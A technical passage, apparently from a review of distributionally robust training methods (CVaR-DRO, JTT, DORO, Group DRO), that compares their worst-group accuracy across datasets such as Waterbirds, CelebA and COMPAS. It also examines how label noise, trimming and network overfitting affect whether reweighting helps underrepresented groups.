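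Which images from each group end up in the error set hardly matters. When Liu and colleagues replaced each one with a random image from the same group, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 86%. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered it to 80.7%. The first classifier misclassifies some of these birds even though they fit the shortcut, because waterbirds are only 23% of the training images. JTT therefore seems to work by correcting the mixture of groups and labels, much as a developer with group labels might do by hand.

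JTT chooses its hard examples once, whereas CVaR-DRO chooses them again at every step. Liu and colleagues tested whether this matters by training a first-stage model for 50 epochs, then replacing the error set with the final model's mistakes at regular intervals. They retuned the other settings each time.

| Error set on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Updated every 10 epochs | 89.2% | 77.1% |
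| Updated every 20 epochs | 86.3% | 72.1% |
| Updated every 30 epochs | 91.4% | 86.8% |
| Updated every 50 epochs | 93.1% | 88.6% |
| Never updated (standard JTT) | 93.3% | 86.7% |

Updating the error set occasionally did no harm, but updating it frequently lowered worst-group accuracy by roughly 10 to 15 points. One possible reason is that a model trained on the error set soon gets those examples right, so they lose their extra weight and relying on the shortcut lowers the training loss again. The test covers only one dataset, and updating every 10 epochs did better than updating every 20, so the results do not establish a smooth trend.

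### Results on four datasets

The following table shows worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. Liu and colleagues tuned every method on validation data with group labels, an advantage that many developers would not have. Group DRO also used group labels on the training data.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% (97.3%) | 47.2% (95.6%) | 67.9% (82.4%) | 57.4% (92.6%) |
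| CVaR-DRO | 75.9% (96.0%) | 64.4% (82.5%) | 68.0% (82.0%) | 60.5% (92.5%) |
| JTT | 86.7% (93.3%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 69.3% (91.1%) |
| Group DRO | 91.4% (93.5%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and Group DRO, while CVaR-DRO closed 21%. CVaR-DRO improved worst-group accuracy by more than about 3 points only on CelebA, where it raised it by 17 points but lowered average accuracy by 13. On the same dataset, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by 34 points and lowered average accuracy by 8.

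JTT's smallest gain was on MultiNLI, where the worst group was also least overrepresented in its error set. On CivilComments, its success may have little to do with demographic identities. Toxic comments about every identity were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, while non-toxic ones were at most a tenth as common. The first classifier's errors were mostly toxic comments, whichever identity they mentioned, and Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two labels does about as well as Group DRO on this dataset.

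The comparison also included Learning from Failure, which Nam and colleagues introduced in 2020. Like CVaR-DRO, it updates the example weights throughout training, but it computes them partly from a second model trained to keep relying on easy cues. Its worst-group accuracy was higher than CVaR-DRO's on Waterbirds (78.0%), CelebA (77.2%) and MultiNLI (70.2%), but lower on CivilComments (58.8%). Constant updating may therefore do less damage when the weights come partly from a model that still relies on those cues.

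### When high loss means a wrong label

An example can also have a high loss because its label is wrong, so methods for noisy labels often do the reverse of DRO. The method in *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) searches the distributions near the training data for the one with the lowest loss. This reduces the weight of high-loss examples, on the assumption that they are probably mislabelled. It would also reduce the weight of a high-loss image of a waterbird on land, which CVaR-DRO would emphasise.

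Mislabelled examples are especially troublesome for CVaR-DRO because improving the model does not remove them from the tail. The more confident a model is in the correct answer, the higher its loss on a label that contradicts it. When α is 0.1, mislabelled examples can fill a tenth of the tail if 1% of labels are wrong, and all of it if 10% are wrong.

*DORO*, also from 2021, tests this on COMPAS. It compares small neural networks trained with ERM, CVaR-DRO and χ²-DRO, measuring accuracy on four overlapping groups: white defendants, all other defendants, men and women. Both DRO methods had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ERM, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. Their training and test losses still fell steadily, so the optimiser was working.

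The researchers then cleaned the data. They trained a model with ERM, deleted the 200 training examples with the highest losses, and repeated this four more times with a fresh model each time. This removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. Both DRO methods became accurate and stable on the remaining 4,049. Finally, they flipped a random 20% of the remaining labels. ERM performed only slightly worse, while both DRO methods became much less accurate and less stable again.

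The flipped labels are the stronger evidence, because the researchers knew those labels were wrong. Nobody showed that the 1,000 deleted examples were errors. Even the best model in the paper predicts reoffending correctly only about 70% of the time, so many high-loss cases must be defendants whose outcomes the recorded features do not predict. Deleting such cases makes the dataset easier for any method, and some of the deleted examples may have belonged to the people DRO should protect.

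JTT has the same weakness. Oh et al. (2022), in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, observed that 10% label noise on Waterbirds and CelebA was enough to impair methods that rely on high loss. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose 10% of the Waterbirds labels flip at random and the first-stage classifier's predictions stay the same. About 450 images that it had classified correctly would then count as errors, and the error set would grow from 257 images to about 685. The share of waterbirds on land in the error set would fall from 19% to about 6%, and two-thirds of the set would be mislabelled images, mostly from the majority groups.

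Mislabelled examples end up in the error set even when the training loss resists label noise, because a model unaffected by the wrong labels still makes predictions that differ from them. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) makes this point and proposes correcting labels first, using each example's nearest neighbours, and only then looking for errors.

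### Trimming before taking the tail

The method that *DORO* introduces, also called DORO, discards the very highest losses before it applies CVaR or χ²-DRO. It assumes that a fraction ε of the training data consists of outliers, which may follow any distribution at all:

training data = (1 − ε) × clean data + ε × outliers

The objective combines a best case with a worst case. Among all the ways to remove a fraction ε of the data, DORO takes the one that leaves the lowest CVaR, and it trains the model to minimise that value. For a given model, the best choice is to remove the examples with the highest losses. Each training step is therefore a small change to minibatch CVaR-DRO:

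1. Draw n examples at random and sort them by loss.
2. Drop the εn examples with the highest losses, rounding down.
3. Compute the CVaR of the rest at level α, and update the model to reduce it.

On CelebA, the CVaR version worked best with α = 0.2 and ε = 0.005. In a batch of 400, it drops the two examples with the highest losses and averages the losses of roughly the next 80. The dropped examples stay in the dataset and can count in a later batch.

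The paper proves that DORO limits the damage from outliers. Let σ be the root-mean-square loss on the clean data. If training finds the exact minimum of the DORO objective, then the model's CVaR on the clean data exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most

(2σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε))

With the CelebA settings, this is 0.71σ. If extreme losses are rarer on the clean data, the bound falls faster as ε shrinks, almost in proportion to ε. The proof does not account for sampling error, and ordinary neural network training cannot guarantee an exact minimum.

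A second theorem bounds the worst group's average loss on clean data by three times the DORO objective or (3σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε)), whichever is larger, where α is now the share of the smallest group. Training cannot lower the second quantity, so it sets a floor on the bound, and this floor is high for small groups. A group with share α can never have an average loss above σ/√α anyway, so the theorem adds information only if ε is below about α/9. For the blond men in CelebA, ε would have to be under 0.1%, but the experiments used 0.5% and 1%.

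Accuracy was higher than one would expect from the theory alone. The table gives mean test accuracy in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals, over ten runs each on COMPAS and CelebA and five on CivilComments. The researchers chose the settings by worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Accuracy | ERM | CVaR-DRO | CVaR-DORO | χ²-DRO | χ²-DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Average | 69.31 ± 0.19 | 68.52 ± 0.31 | 69.38 ± 0.10 | 67.93 ± 0.40 | 69.62 ± 0.16 |
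| COMPAS | Worst group | 68.83 ± 0.18 | 68.22 ± 0.30 | 69.11 ± 0.05 | 67.32 ± 0.60 | 69.22 ± 0.11 |
| CelebA | Average | 95.01 ± 0.38 | 82.83 ± 1.33 | 92.91 ± 0.48 | 83.85 ± 1.42 | 82.18 ± 1.17 |
| CelebA | Worst group | 53.94 ± 2.02 | 66.44 ± 2.34 | 72.17 ± 3.14 | 67.76 ± 3.22 | 68.33 ± 1.79 |
| CivilComments | Average | 92.04 ± 0.24 | 89.11 ± 0.76 | 90.45 ± 0.70 | 90.08 ± 0.92 | 90.11 ± 1.09 |
| CivilComments | Worst group | 64.62 ± 2.48 | 63.90 ± 4.42 | 68.00 ± 2.10 | 65.55 ± 1.51 | 67.19 ± 2.51 |

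Without trimming, CVaR-DRO had lower mean worst-group accuracy than ERM on COMPAS and CivilComments. Trimming (CVaR-DORO) helped most on CelebA, where it raised worst-group accuracy by about 6 points and recovered 10 points of average accuracy. On COMPAS, worst-group accuracy with trimming was only 0.3 points higher than with ERM. On CivilComments, the intervals for CVaR-DORO overlap with those of both CVaR-DRO and ERM. Trimming made little difference for χ²-DRO on CelebA. These figures are not comparable with those of Liu and colleagues, because the CelebA experiments used a smaller network and 16 overlapping groups.

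### The people whom trimming can discard

A rare group that the model serves badly can have the highest losses, in which case trimming removes its examples first. In the ten-point example, suppose group A's case with a loss of 1.6 is mislabelled. With ε = 0.1, DORO drops group B's hard case, which has a loss of 2.0, and keeps the mislabelled one. The CVaR of the remaining nine is 1.07, which is below group B's average loss of 1.2, so the objective no longer bounds that average.

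No algorithm can avoid this problem using the training data alone. The proof in *DORO* rests on a choice between two models, which works with these numbers:

- Model 1 has a loss of 0 on 95% of the training examples and 4 on the other 5%.
- Model 2 has a loss of 0.5 on every example.

If the 5% are real people, Model 1 has a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.2, and Model 2 is better by 0.5. If they are errors, Model 1 has a CVaR of 0 on the clean data and is better by 0.5. The training data are identical in both cases, so any rule for choosing between the models is wrong in one of them. DORO with ε = 0.05 always picks Model 1, which is right only if the 5% are errors, while CVaR-DRO always picks Model 2, which is right only if they are real people.

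A CelebA batch of 400 images contains three or four blond men on average, and DORO with ε = 0.01 drops four images from each batch. Over the whole training set, that would be 1,628 images, more than the 1,387 images of blond men. With α fixed at 0.2, worst-group accuracy rose as ε increased from 0 to 0.005 and then fell. The researchers conjecture that about 0.5% of CelebA is noise, but accuracy could also have started to fall there because DORO was dropping blond men.

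Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models Under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, extended trimming to models used in medicine to predict the time until an event such as death. The standard Cox model compares each person who dies with everyone still under observation at that moment, so its loss does not split into one number per person and DORO's sorting step does not apply directly. Kim and colleagues instead adjust two sets of weights during training. One reduces the weight on suspected outliers, and the other concentrates on the worst-off fraction α of what remains. For ordinary losses, CVaR-DORO is a special case of this method.

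The C-index measures performance as the proportion of comparable pairs of people that the model ranks in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. In a simulation with 90% majority, 8% minority and 2% outliers in the training data, the Cox model had a worst-group C-index of about 0.55. Trimming 5% of the data raised the worst-group C-index to about 0.70. Without trimming, the method fluctuated widely, as did χ²-DRO.

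A harder simulation used the same mixture, but with ten features instead of two, fewer training examples, and incomplete survival times for half the people. These are the mean worst-group C-indices over ten runs:

| Method | 500 training examples | 1,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cox model | 0.456 | 0.449 |
| Robust, no trimming | 0.469 | 0.441 |
| Robust, 1% trimmed | 0.475 | 0.522 |
| Robust, 2% trimmed | 0.522 | 0.455 |
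| Robust, 5% trimmed | 0.458 | 0.460 |

With a 5% trimming budget, the gain for the worst group almost disappeared, although the overall C-index was the highest among the robust versions. This would be expected if trimming had begun to remove the minority. After removing all the outliers, a 5% budget can still remove another 3% of the data, which is equal in size to more than a third of the minority. However, the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and even the best versions ranked the worst group barely better than chance.

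Kim and colleagues also used records of 1,793 breast-cancer patients, grouped by tumour type and age. They planted outliers by giving the 2% of training patients at highest risk new survival times that contradicted their risk. With linear models, the worst-group C-index was 0.501 for the Cox model, 0.574 for χ²-DRO and 0.613 with trimming. In a second dataset of 7,874 Minnesota residents, the three scores were 0.618, 0.626 and 0.631, and these differences are small compared with the standard deviations of about 0.04. With neural networks and the same 2% of outliers, trimming scored below the best alternative on both datasets. The planted outliers also made the test favourable to trimming, because they contradicted a fitted model about as sharply as possible and so probably had very high losses.

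### Telling a rare group from an error

Losses alone cannot distinguish minority examples from errors, so a method needs an assumption about how the two differ. DORO implicitly assumes that errors have higher losses. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) assumes instead that a simple rule can describe a real group, such as "waterbirds with land in the background", while randomly mislabelled examples have no feature in common. Its adversary must therefore compute example weights from features, using a small network or a linear layer whose complexity the developer restricts, and cannot weight each example individually.

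This method matched Group DRO on datasets with known groups without using group labels on the training examples. It was also robust to random label noise, to which CVaR-DRO and JTT were highly susceptible. But real labelling errors often follow a pattern. If annotators regularly mark harmless comments in one dialect as toxic, a simple rule can also pick out those comments, and the opponent will give more weight to the wrong labels. The method also loses CVaR's protection for people whom no simple rule can describe.

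Oh and colleagues use the model's uncertainty instead of its loss, because flipping an example's label changes its loss but not the probabilities that a given model predicts for it. In a simplified problem with binary features and a linear model, they find that wrong labels are overrepresented among the examples with the highest losses but not among those with the highest uncertainty. They assume that a model's predictions are uncertain on the examples that its shortcut does not fit. Neural networks often make confident errors on exactly those examples, so the method also needs a noise-resistant loss, a penalty on overconfidence and a Bayesian network, which estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. With these additions, the method had higher worst-group accuracy than strong alternatives on several noisy benchmarks.

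Tracking losses over time might also help separate mislabelled examples from minority ones. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes an ensemble that gives extra weight to high-loss examples. When 10% and 20% of the labels in an image dataset were deliberately corrupted, this ensemble still did better than ensembles that upweighted random examples or none. The proposed explanation is that mislabelled examples have erratic losses, while minority examples have consistently high losses and so stay selected. The tail measurements from Waterbirds fit this explanation poorly, because waterbirds on land, a real minority, kept moving in and out of the tail.

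Group labels can make training more robust to mislabelled examples. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a small, carefully labelled set with known groups to weight the rest of the data. When the researchers corrupted up to 40% of the class labels in the rest, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, and almost all the mislabelled minority examples received weights close to zero. In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao and colleagues (2026) prove that, when all the groups are known, their algorithm for training a single artificial neuron comes within a constant factor of the best achievable worst-case loss under arbitrary label noise. Group DRO can only reweight whole groups, so it cannot single out the mislabelled examples, but it requires the group labels that CVaR-DRO was meant to do without.

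## Why a neural classifier can cancel the effect of reweighting

Even when every label is correct, CVaR-DRO can produce much the same classifier as ERM. This can happen because every error counts equally toward accuracy, or because a large network can fit every training example, which leaves no high losses to reweight.

### When every error costs the same

Suppose a developer scores a classifier by the zero-one loss, and the classifier is deterministic, so it always gives the same answer to the same input. If its error rate is at least α, errors fill the whole tail and CVaR is 1. If its error rate is lower, the tail holds all of its errors plus some correct answers, and CVaR is the error rate divided by α. So:

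CVaR of a deterministic classifier's errors = the smaller of 1 and (error rate / α)

This formula depends on the classifier only through its average error, so the classifier with the lowest average error also has the lowest CVaR at any α.

In the earlier example with a 5% minority, the lopsided model has an error rate of 4.9% and the even model has one of 6.2%. At α = 0.1, their CVaRs are 0.49 and 0.62, so minimizing CVaR favors the lopsided model, although it misclassifies 60% of the minority and the even model misclassifies only 10%. At α = 0.04, both have a CVaR of 1. The opponent can build the worst subpopulation from any examples, so it picks each model's errors, whether they fall on one group or are scattered across everyone.

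Zhai and colleagues prove in *Boosted CVaR Classification* that if at least one classifier in any collection of deterministic classifiers has an error rate below α, minimising CVaR selects exactly the same classifiers as minimising the average error. If none does, they all have a CVaR of 1, so CVaR cannot be used to rank them.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, had already proved a similar result for uncertainty sets limited by an f-divergence, a family of distances that includes the chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler divergences. As long as the worst-case error rate is below 1, a model with a lower average error always has a lower worst-case error. With χ²-DRO and a radius of 0.5, for example, the worst-case error rate is 26.5% for the lopsided model and 30.3% for the even one.

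Networks train on cross-entropy, which gives a confident error a higher loss than a narrow miss, so DRO and ERM can still reach different models. Hu and colleagues argue that this difference may not help accuracy. For models with a single numerical output, they prove that any stationary point of DRO training is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss function, which penalises large errors more heavily. They also prove that, with unlimited data and a completely flexible model, the classifier with the fewest errors on the training distribution is among the best solutions to DRO. This second proof requires a smooth divergence, so it covers χ²-DRO but not CVaR, which puts a hard cap on weights.

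Their experiments used linear classifiers on eight public datasets and an uncertainty set limited by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. DRO had a higher average test error than ERM on all eight, from 15.4% against 15.3% on Adult to 30.8% against 25.2% on a set of satellite images. By their theorem, its worst-case error was also higher. When the researchers measured cross-entropy instead, DRO did have the lowest worst-case loss. The optimisation had worked, but the lower worst-case loss did not lead to a lower worst-case classification error.

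The formula also affects how to read the CelebA results of Liu and colleagues, where CVaR-DRO helped the worst group but lowered average accuracy. At α = 0.2, ERM's average accuracy of 95.6% implies that the CVaR of its errors is 0.22, while CVaR-DRO's 82.5% implies 0.875. By that measure the robust model is much worse, and the benefit to blond men is visible only with group labels. Hu and colleagues recommend restricting the opponent to reweighting whole groups, so that the worst-case error is no longer determined by average error.

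### Choosing a classifier at random

The formula does not hold for a classifier that answers partly at random, because an example's expected loss can be anything between 0 and 1. Zhai and colleagues give the example of five classifiers that are each 90% accurate, no two of which are wrong about the same case. A system that picks one of the five at random for each prediction is still 90% accurate on average, but it has a 20% chance of error on half the cases and no chance of error on the rest. At α = 0.1, each individual classifier has a CVaR of 1, while the random mixture has a CVaR of 0.2. At the same average error, a randomised classifier never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one.

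This example makes randomisation look slightly better than it is, since a majority vote of the five classifiers would be right every time. But it does show that with randomisation, errors no longer fall on the same people at every prediction.

To train such a mixture, Zhai and colleagues adapted boosting, a classic technique that trains a series of models and gives more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Their main algorithm, α-AdaLPBoost, works as follows:

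1. Train a model on the weighted examples, starting with equal weights.
2. Multiply the weight of each example that the model gets wrong by about 2.7, then rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
3. Repeat until there are 50 or 100 models.
4. Use linear programming on validation data to find the probability of drawing each model that gives the lowest CVaR at the chosen α.

A developer who later wants a different α has to repeat only the last step.

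The method's guarantee assumes that training can always find a model with a weighted error of at most g, whatever the weights. A model drawn uniformly from the T trained models then misclassifies each of the N training examples with probability at most about g + √(ln N / 2T). The researchers trained on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. With 100 models, the second term is 0.23, and reducing it to 0.1 would take more than 500 models.

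The tests covered COMPAS, CelebA, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At small α, the ensembles had a much lower test CVaR than ERM. At large α, the linear program put nearly all the probability on the first model, which was trained with equal weights, so the results matched ERM. Training 30 models took only three to six times as long as ERM, because each started from a partly trained network and needed just a short run.

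Some of the ensembles' advantage at small α follows from the formula for CVaR. A deterministic classifier that misclassifies 30% of COMPAS defendants has a CVaR of 1 at every α up to 0.3. An ensemble has a lower CVaR whenever the cases that every member misclassifies make up less than a fraction α of the data. The tests also did not measure accuracy on demographic groups, and a lower CVaR does not necessarily improve it. Zhai and colleagues observed that the ensembles reduced the tail loss by lowering accuracy on the majority.

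People can also exploit random decisions. If a fifth of the models would approve a loan application and each submission draws a new model, an applicant who applies five times has a 67% chance of approval.

Boosting needs training errors to work with. If the first model classifies every training example correctly, step 2 changes nothing.

### When the network fits every example

Large networks often classify every training example correctly. If a network gives each correct label a probability of at least 0.999, every loss is at most about 0.001, and so is CVaR at any α. The network is then close to optimal for ERM, CVaR-DRO and Group DRO. CVaR bounds the average loss of every large group in the training set, but a network can make that bound small by memorising the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, without learning to recognise new ones.

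A large network can fit the same data perfectly in many ways. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that in certain models reweighting does not steer training towards a better fit. Their theory covers every method that repeatedly updates a model on a weighted average of its training losses, including CVaR-DRO, χ²-DRO and Group DRO.

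The argument is simplest for a linear model with more parameters than training examples, trained on the squared loss. Each gradient step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters. Reweighting changes only the multiples, so the parameters always equal their starting values plus a linear combination of the inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, exactly one set of parameters of this form fits all the labels. Any reweighting that drives the training error to zero therefore leads to the same parameters.

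Suppose a model has three parameters, all starting at zero, and two training examples. One has input (1, 0, 1) and label +1, and the other has input (0, 1, 1) and label −1. The parameters (1, −1, 0) fit both labels exactly and equal the first input minus the second. The parameters (0, −2, 1) also fit both labels exactly, but no linear combination of the two inputs produces them, so gradient descent cannot reach them from zero. Giving one example 99% of the weight changes the path and speed of training, but training still ends at (1, −1, 0).

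Zhai and colleagues checked this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, Group DRO and a method that gave both digits equal total weight all converged to the same parameters.

Extending the result to neural networks requires stronger assumptions. The network must be fully connected and very wide, with a particular kind of random initialisation. It must train on the squared loss at a low learning rate for an unlimited time, and each example's weight must settle at a value above zero. Under these conditions, the network behaves almost like a linear model throughout training, and the gap between its predictions and those of an ERM network shrinks to zero as the width grows.

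CVaR-DRO violates the condition on the weights because it gives zero weight to every example outside the tail. The theorem for linear models has no such condition. It applies to CVaR-DRO whenever training drives CVaR to zero, because the average loss is never higher than CVaR.

In classification, the logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy) approaches zero but never reaches it, so the parameters of a linear classifier that fits its training data keep growing. Their direction determines the predicted labels, and it converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary between the classes is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. This classifier depends on the data but not on how the examples are weighted, again provided that no example's weight fades to zero.

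However, convergence is extremely slow. Zhai and colleagues repeated the six-image test with the logistic loss for 10 million passes through the data. A small gap remained between the directions found by ERM and the reweighted methods when the losses became too small for the computer to represent. Real training stops much sooner, so the weights may still influence the result somewhat.

### Group DRO with and without regularisation

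Sagawa and colleagues ran the main experiment on this problem with Group DRO, which uses group labels, so it is only indirect evidence about CVaR-DRO. They fine-tuned two pretrained networks, ResNet50 for images and BERT for text, in three ways. The first used standard settings and trained until the network fitted the data. The second used a much stronger ℓ2 penalty, which discourages large parameters. The third used early stopping, which ends training after a few epochs. The last two are forms of regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data. The table shows accuracy on the worst group.

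| Setting | Dataset | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | CelebA | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
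| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, both methods fitted even the worst group almost perfectly in training. Their worst-group test accuracy was nearly the same on CelebA and MultiNLI, but Group DRO was 17 points ahead on Waterbirds. This gap does not contradict the theory, because ResNet50 is not a very wide, fully connected network and is trained for a finite time.

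Regularisation alone lowered worst-group accuracy. Under early stopping, ERM's worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 60.0% to 6.7%. A regularised network can no longer fit every training example, and ERM concentrates the errors in the group that counts least in the average. Group DRO instead puts more weight on the group with the highest loss, and its average accuracy under early stopping was only 1 to 3 points lower than ERM's.

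Sagawa and colleagues needed a much stronger penalty than the usual coefficient of 0.0001 for ResNet50. They used 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. A stronger penalty did not help BERT on MultiNLI, but early stopping did. Finding a setting that works requires validation data, preferably with group labels.

Zhai and colleagues later explained theoretically why a mild penalty is not enough. For very wide networks and the squared loss, if a regularised model still gets its training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most an amount proportional to √ε. Regularisation must therefore noticeably worsen the fit to the training data before reweighting can make much difference. The result does not require positive weights, so it also applies to CVaR-DRO.

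Even with regularisation, a model can generalise worse on small groups than on large ones. In the Waterbirds model trained with Group DRO and a strong penalty, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy for the smallest group and 1.0 point below for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant chosen by the developer. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and would add 0.03 for a group of 3,500. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. CVaR-DRO cannot use this correction because it is not given the groups or their sizes.

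Fixed weights can also work when a network no longer fits all of its training data. Sagawa and colleagues tuned the penalty and the stopping time separately for each method, including one that sampled all groups equally often. That method reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds, against 63.7% for ERM and 91.4% for Group DRO. On MultiNLI, however, it reached only 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4%.

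### Two networks on the same photographs

Curi and colleagues tested CVaR itself by training two image networks, VGG16 and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 after making some classes much rarer than others. They left the test set balanced, kept α at 0.1 and varied the degree of imbalance. Their sampling algorithm, ADA-CVaR, had clearly higher test accuracy than ERM with VGG16, but the two methods were close with ResNet-18.

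Curi and colleagues suggest that ResNet-18 may have fitted the training data perfectly, which would make both the average loss and CVaR zero. VGG16 still made mistakes, so CVaR training had losses left to reduce. This explanation matches the results of Sagawa and colleagues, but two networks are a small sample, and they differ in more than how well they fit the data. The comparison also measured average accuracy on the balanced test set, so it does not show accuracy on the rarest class.

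### Making the weights matter again

Zhai and colleagues doubt that early stopping is a general solution. They cite earlier benchmarks, including WILDS, in which reweighting methods did not significantly improve on ERM in realistic applications, even with early stopping.

One way to preserve the effect of reweighting is to replace cross-entropy with a loss that shrinks more slowly. Once a classifier is confident, the logistic loss is roughly e^(−m), where m is the margin, a measure of how far the example is on the correct side of the boundary. Multiplying that loss by 10 is the same as subtracting 2.3 from the margin, which hardly matters once margins are large. If the loss is 1/m instead, multiplying it by 10 is the same as dividing the margin by 10, however large the margin is. Ke Alexander Wang and colleagues showed in 2022 that with losses like 1/m, the weights affect which linear classifier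 training finally reaches. In the six-image test, the directions found by ERM and the reweighted methods were still moving apart when training ended.

Logit adjustment changes the classifier's raw scores during training so that rare classes or groups get larger margins. Dividing the scores by a different number for each class changes the final solution, while adding a constant affects only how training reaches it. The developer has to know which classes or groups are rare, so the method can correct for a rare label but not for an unrecorded attribute.

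Pretraining works differently because it changes the starting point. In the theory, the final model depends on the training examples and the starting point, so a better starting point should lead to a better model whatever weights the examples are given. But pretraining does not guarantee this, since the ResNet50 and BERT networks that failed on their worst groups were both pretrained. More recent pretrained models can fail this way too, as TabPFN did in the 2026 simulation by Kim, Jo and Chae.

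A developer can also freeze a pretrained network and train only its last layer, a linear classifier on the features the rest of the network computes. ResNet50 computes 2,048 features, while Waterbirds has 4,795 training images and CelebA has 162,770. With more images than features, the inputs to the last layer cannot be linearly independent, so the theorem for linear models does not apply and reweighting can change the solution. The last layer might still separate the training classes perfectly if the network has already trained on the same images. Training the last layer on images the network has not seen makes that less likely.

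In their ImageNet tests, Levy and colleagues trained only the last layer on frozen features, and accuracy on the worst classes improved. The frozen features limit this gain, because reweighting cannot help the last layer recover a distinction that those features don't capture. Kim, Jo and Chae's remedy for TabPFN also leaves most of the pretrained model unchanged and trains only a small number of parameters with DRO.

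## Choosing the tail size and selecting the model

Reweighting does little once a network fits every training example, so a developer who uses CVaR-DRO has to choose the regularisation strength and when to stop training, as well as the tail size. These choices can change worst-group accuracy by more than switching from ERM to CVaR-DRO does. Developers usually keep the model with the highest average validation accuracy, which often removes the protection for the worst group.

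### The settings and their effects

| Setting | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tail size α | Usually rises as α grows | Often peaks at an intermediate α |
| Regularisation | Usually falls somewhat as regularisation gets stronger | Can rise sharply, provided that training gives the worst group extra weight |
| Training time | Usually rises, then levels off | Can fall once the network starts to memorise its rare cases |
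| Learning rate | Suffers if the rate is too high or too low | Suffers in the same way, and a high rate adds to the swings between epochs |

The best learning rate and ℓ2 penalty also differed between methods on Waterbirds, where Liu and colleagues tried three combinations of the two. When they selected by worst-group accuracy, ERM did best with the highest rate and the weakest penalty (0.001 and 0.0001), CVaR-DRO with the middle pair (0.0001 and 0.1), and JTT and Group DRO with the lowest rate and the strongest penalty (0.00001 and 1). The rate and the penalty change together in this grid, so the results cannot separate their effects. Selecting by average accuracy instead typically led to weaker penalties and longer training, which allow a network to fit all the training data.

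If the developer saves one model per epoch, even this small grid produces up to 2,700 candidates on Waterbirds, from three values of α, three combinations of rate and penalty, and up to 300 epochs.

### How large the tail should be

CVaR's bound covers only groups with a share of at least α, so in theory α should equal the share of the smallest group that matters. In CelebA, that group is blond men, with a share of about 0.0085.

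A larger α weakens the guarantee for this group but does not remove it. The tail contains the highest losses, so if losses are never negative, a group smaller than the tail cannot have a higher total loss than the tail. The average loss of a group with share p below α is therefore at most α/p times the CVaR. With α = 0.1, the bound for blond men is 11.7 times the CVaR.

A larger tail weakens the bound, but it gives each update more examples to average over, and mislabelled images make up a smaller share of it. If 0.5% of CelebA is noise, as *DORO* conjectures, the noisy images could fill 59% of a tail of 0.0085 but only 5% of a tail of 0.1.

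In the CelebA experiments of *DORO*, the best α was indeed far above 0.0085. It was 0.1 for CVaR-DRO. For CVaR-DORO, it was 0.25 when the method trimmed 1% of each batch, and worst-group accuracy was lower at 0.3. Average accuracy generally rose with α. For CVaR-DRO without trimming, the difference between two nearby values was large:

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
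| CVaR-DRO, α = 0.1 | 82.8% | 66.4% |
| CVaR-DRO, α = 0.2 | 95.5% | 49.9% |
| ERM | 95.0% | 53.9% |

Doubling α raised average accuracy by almost 13 points and lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 16, to below that of ERM. The researchers used group labels to select the best epoch in all three cases.

Liu and colleagues, by contrast, got their best CelebA result with α = 0.00852, exactly the value that theory suggests. The two experiments differed in several ways:

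| | Liu and colleagues | *DORO* |
|---|---|---|
| Best α for CVaR-DRO | 0.00852 | 0.1 |
| Groups | 4: hair colour combined with gender | 16 overlapping: hair colour combined with each of 8 features |
| Smallest group | Blond men | Blond men |
| Network | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |
| Batch size | 128 | 400 |
| Images in the tail of each batch | 1.1 | 40 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 0.1 | 0.001 |
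| Training time | Up to 50 epochs | 30 epochs |
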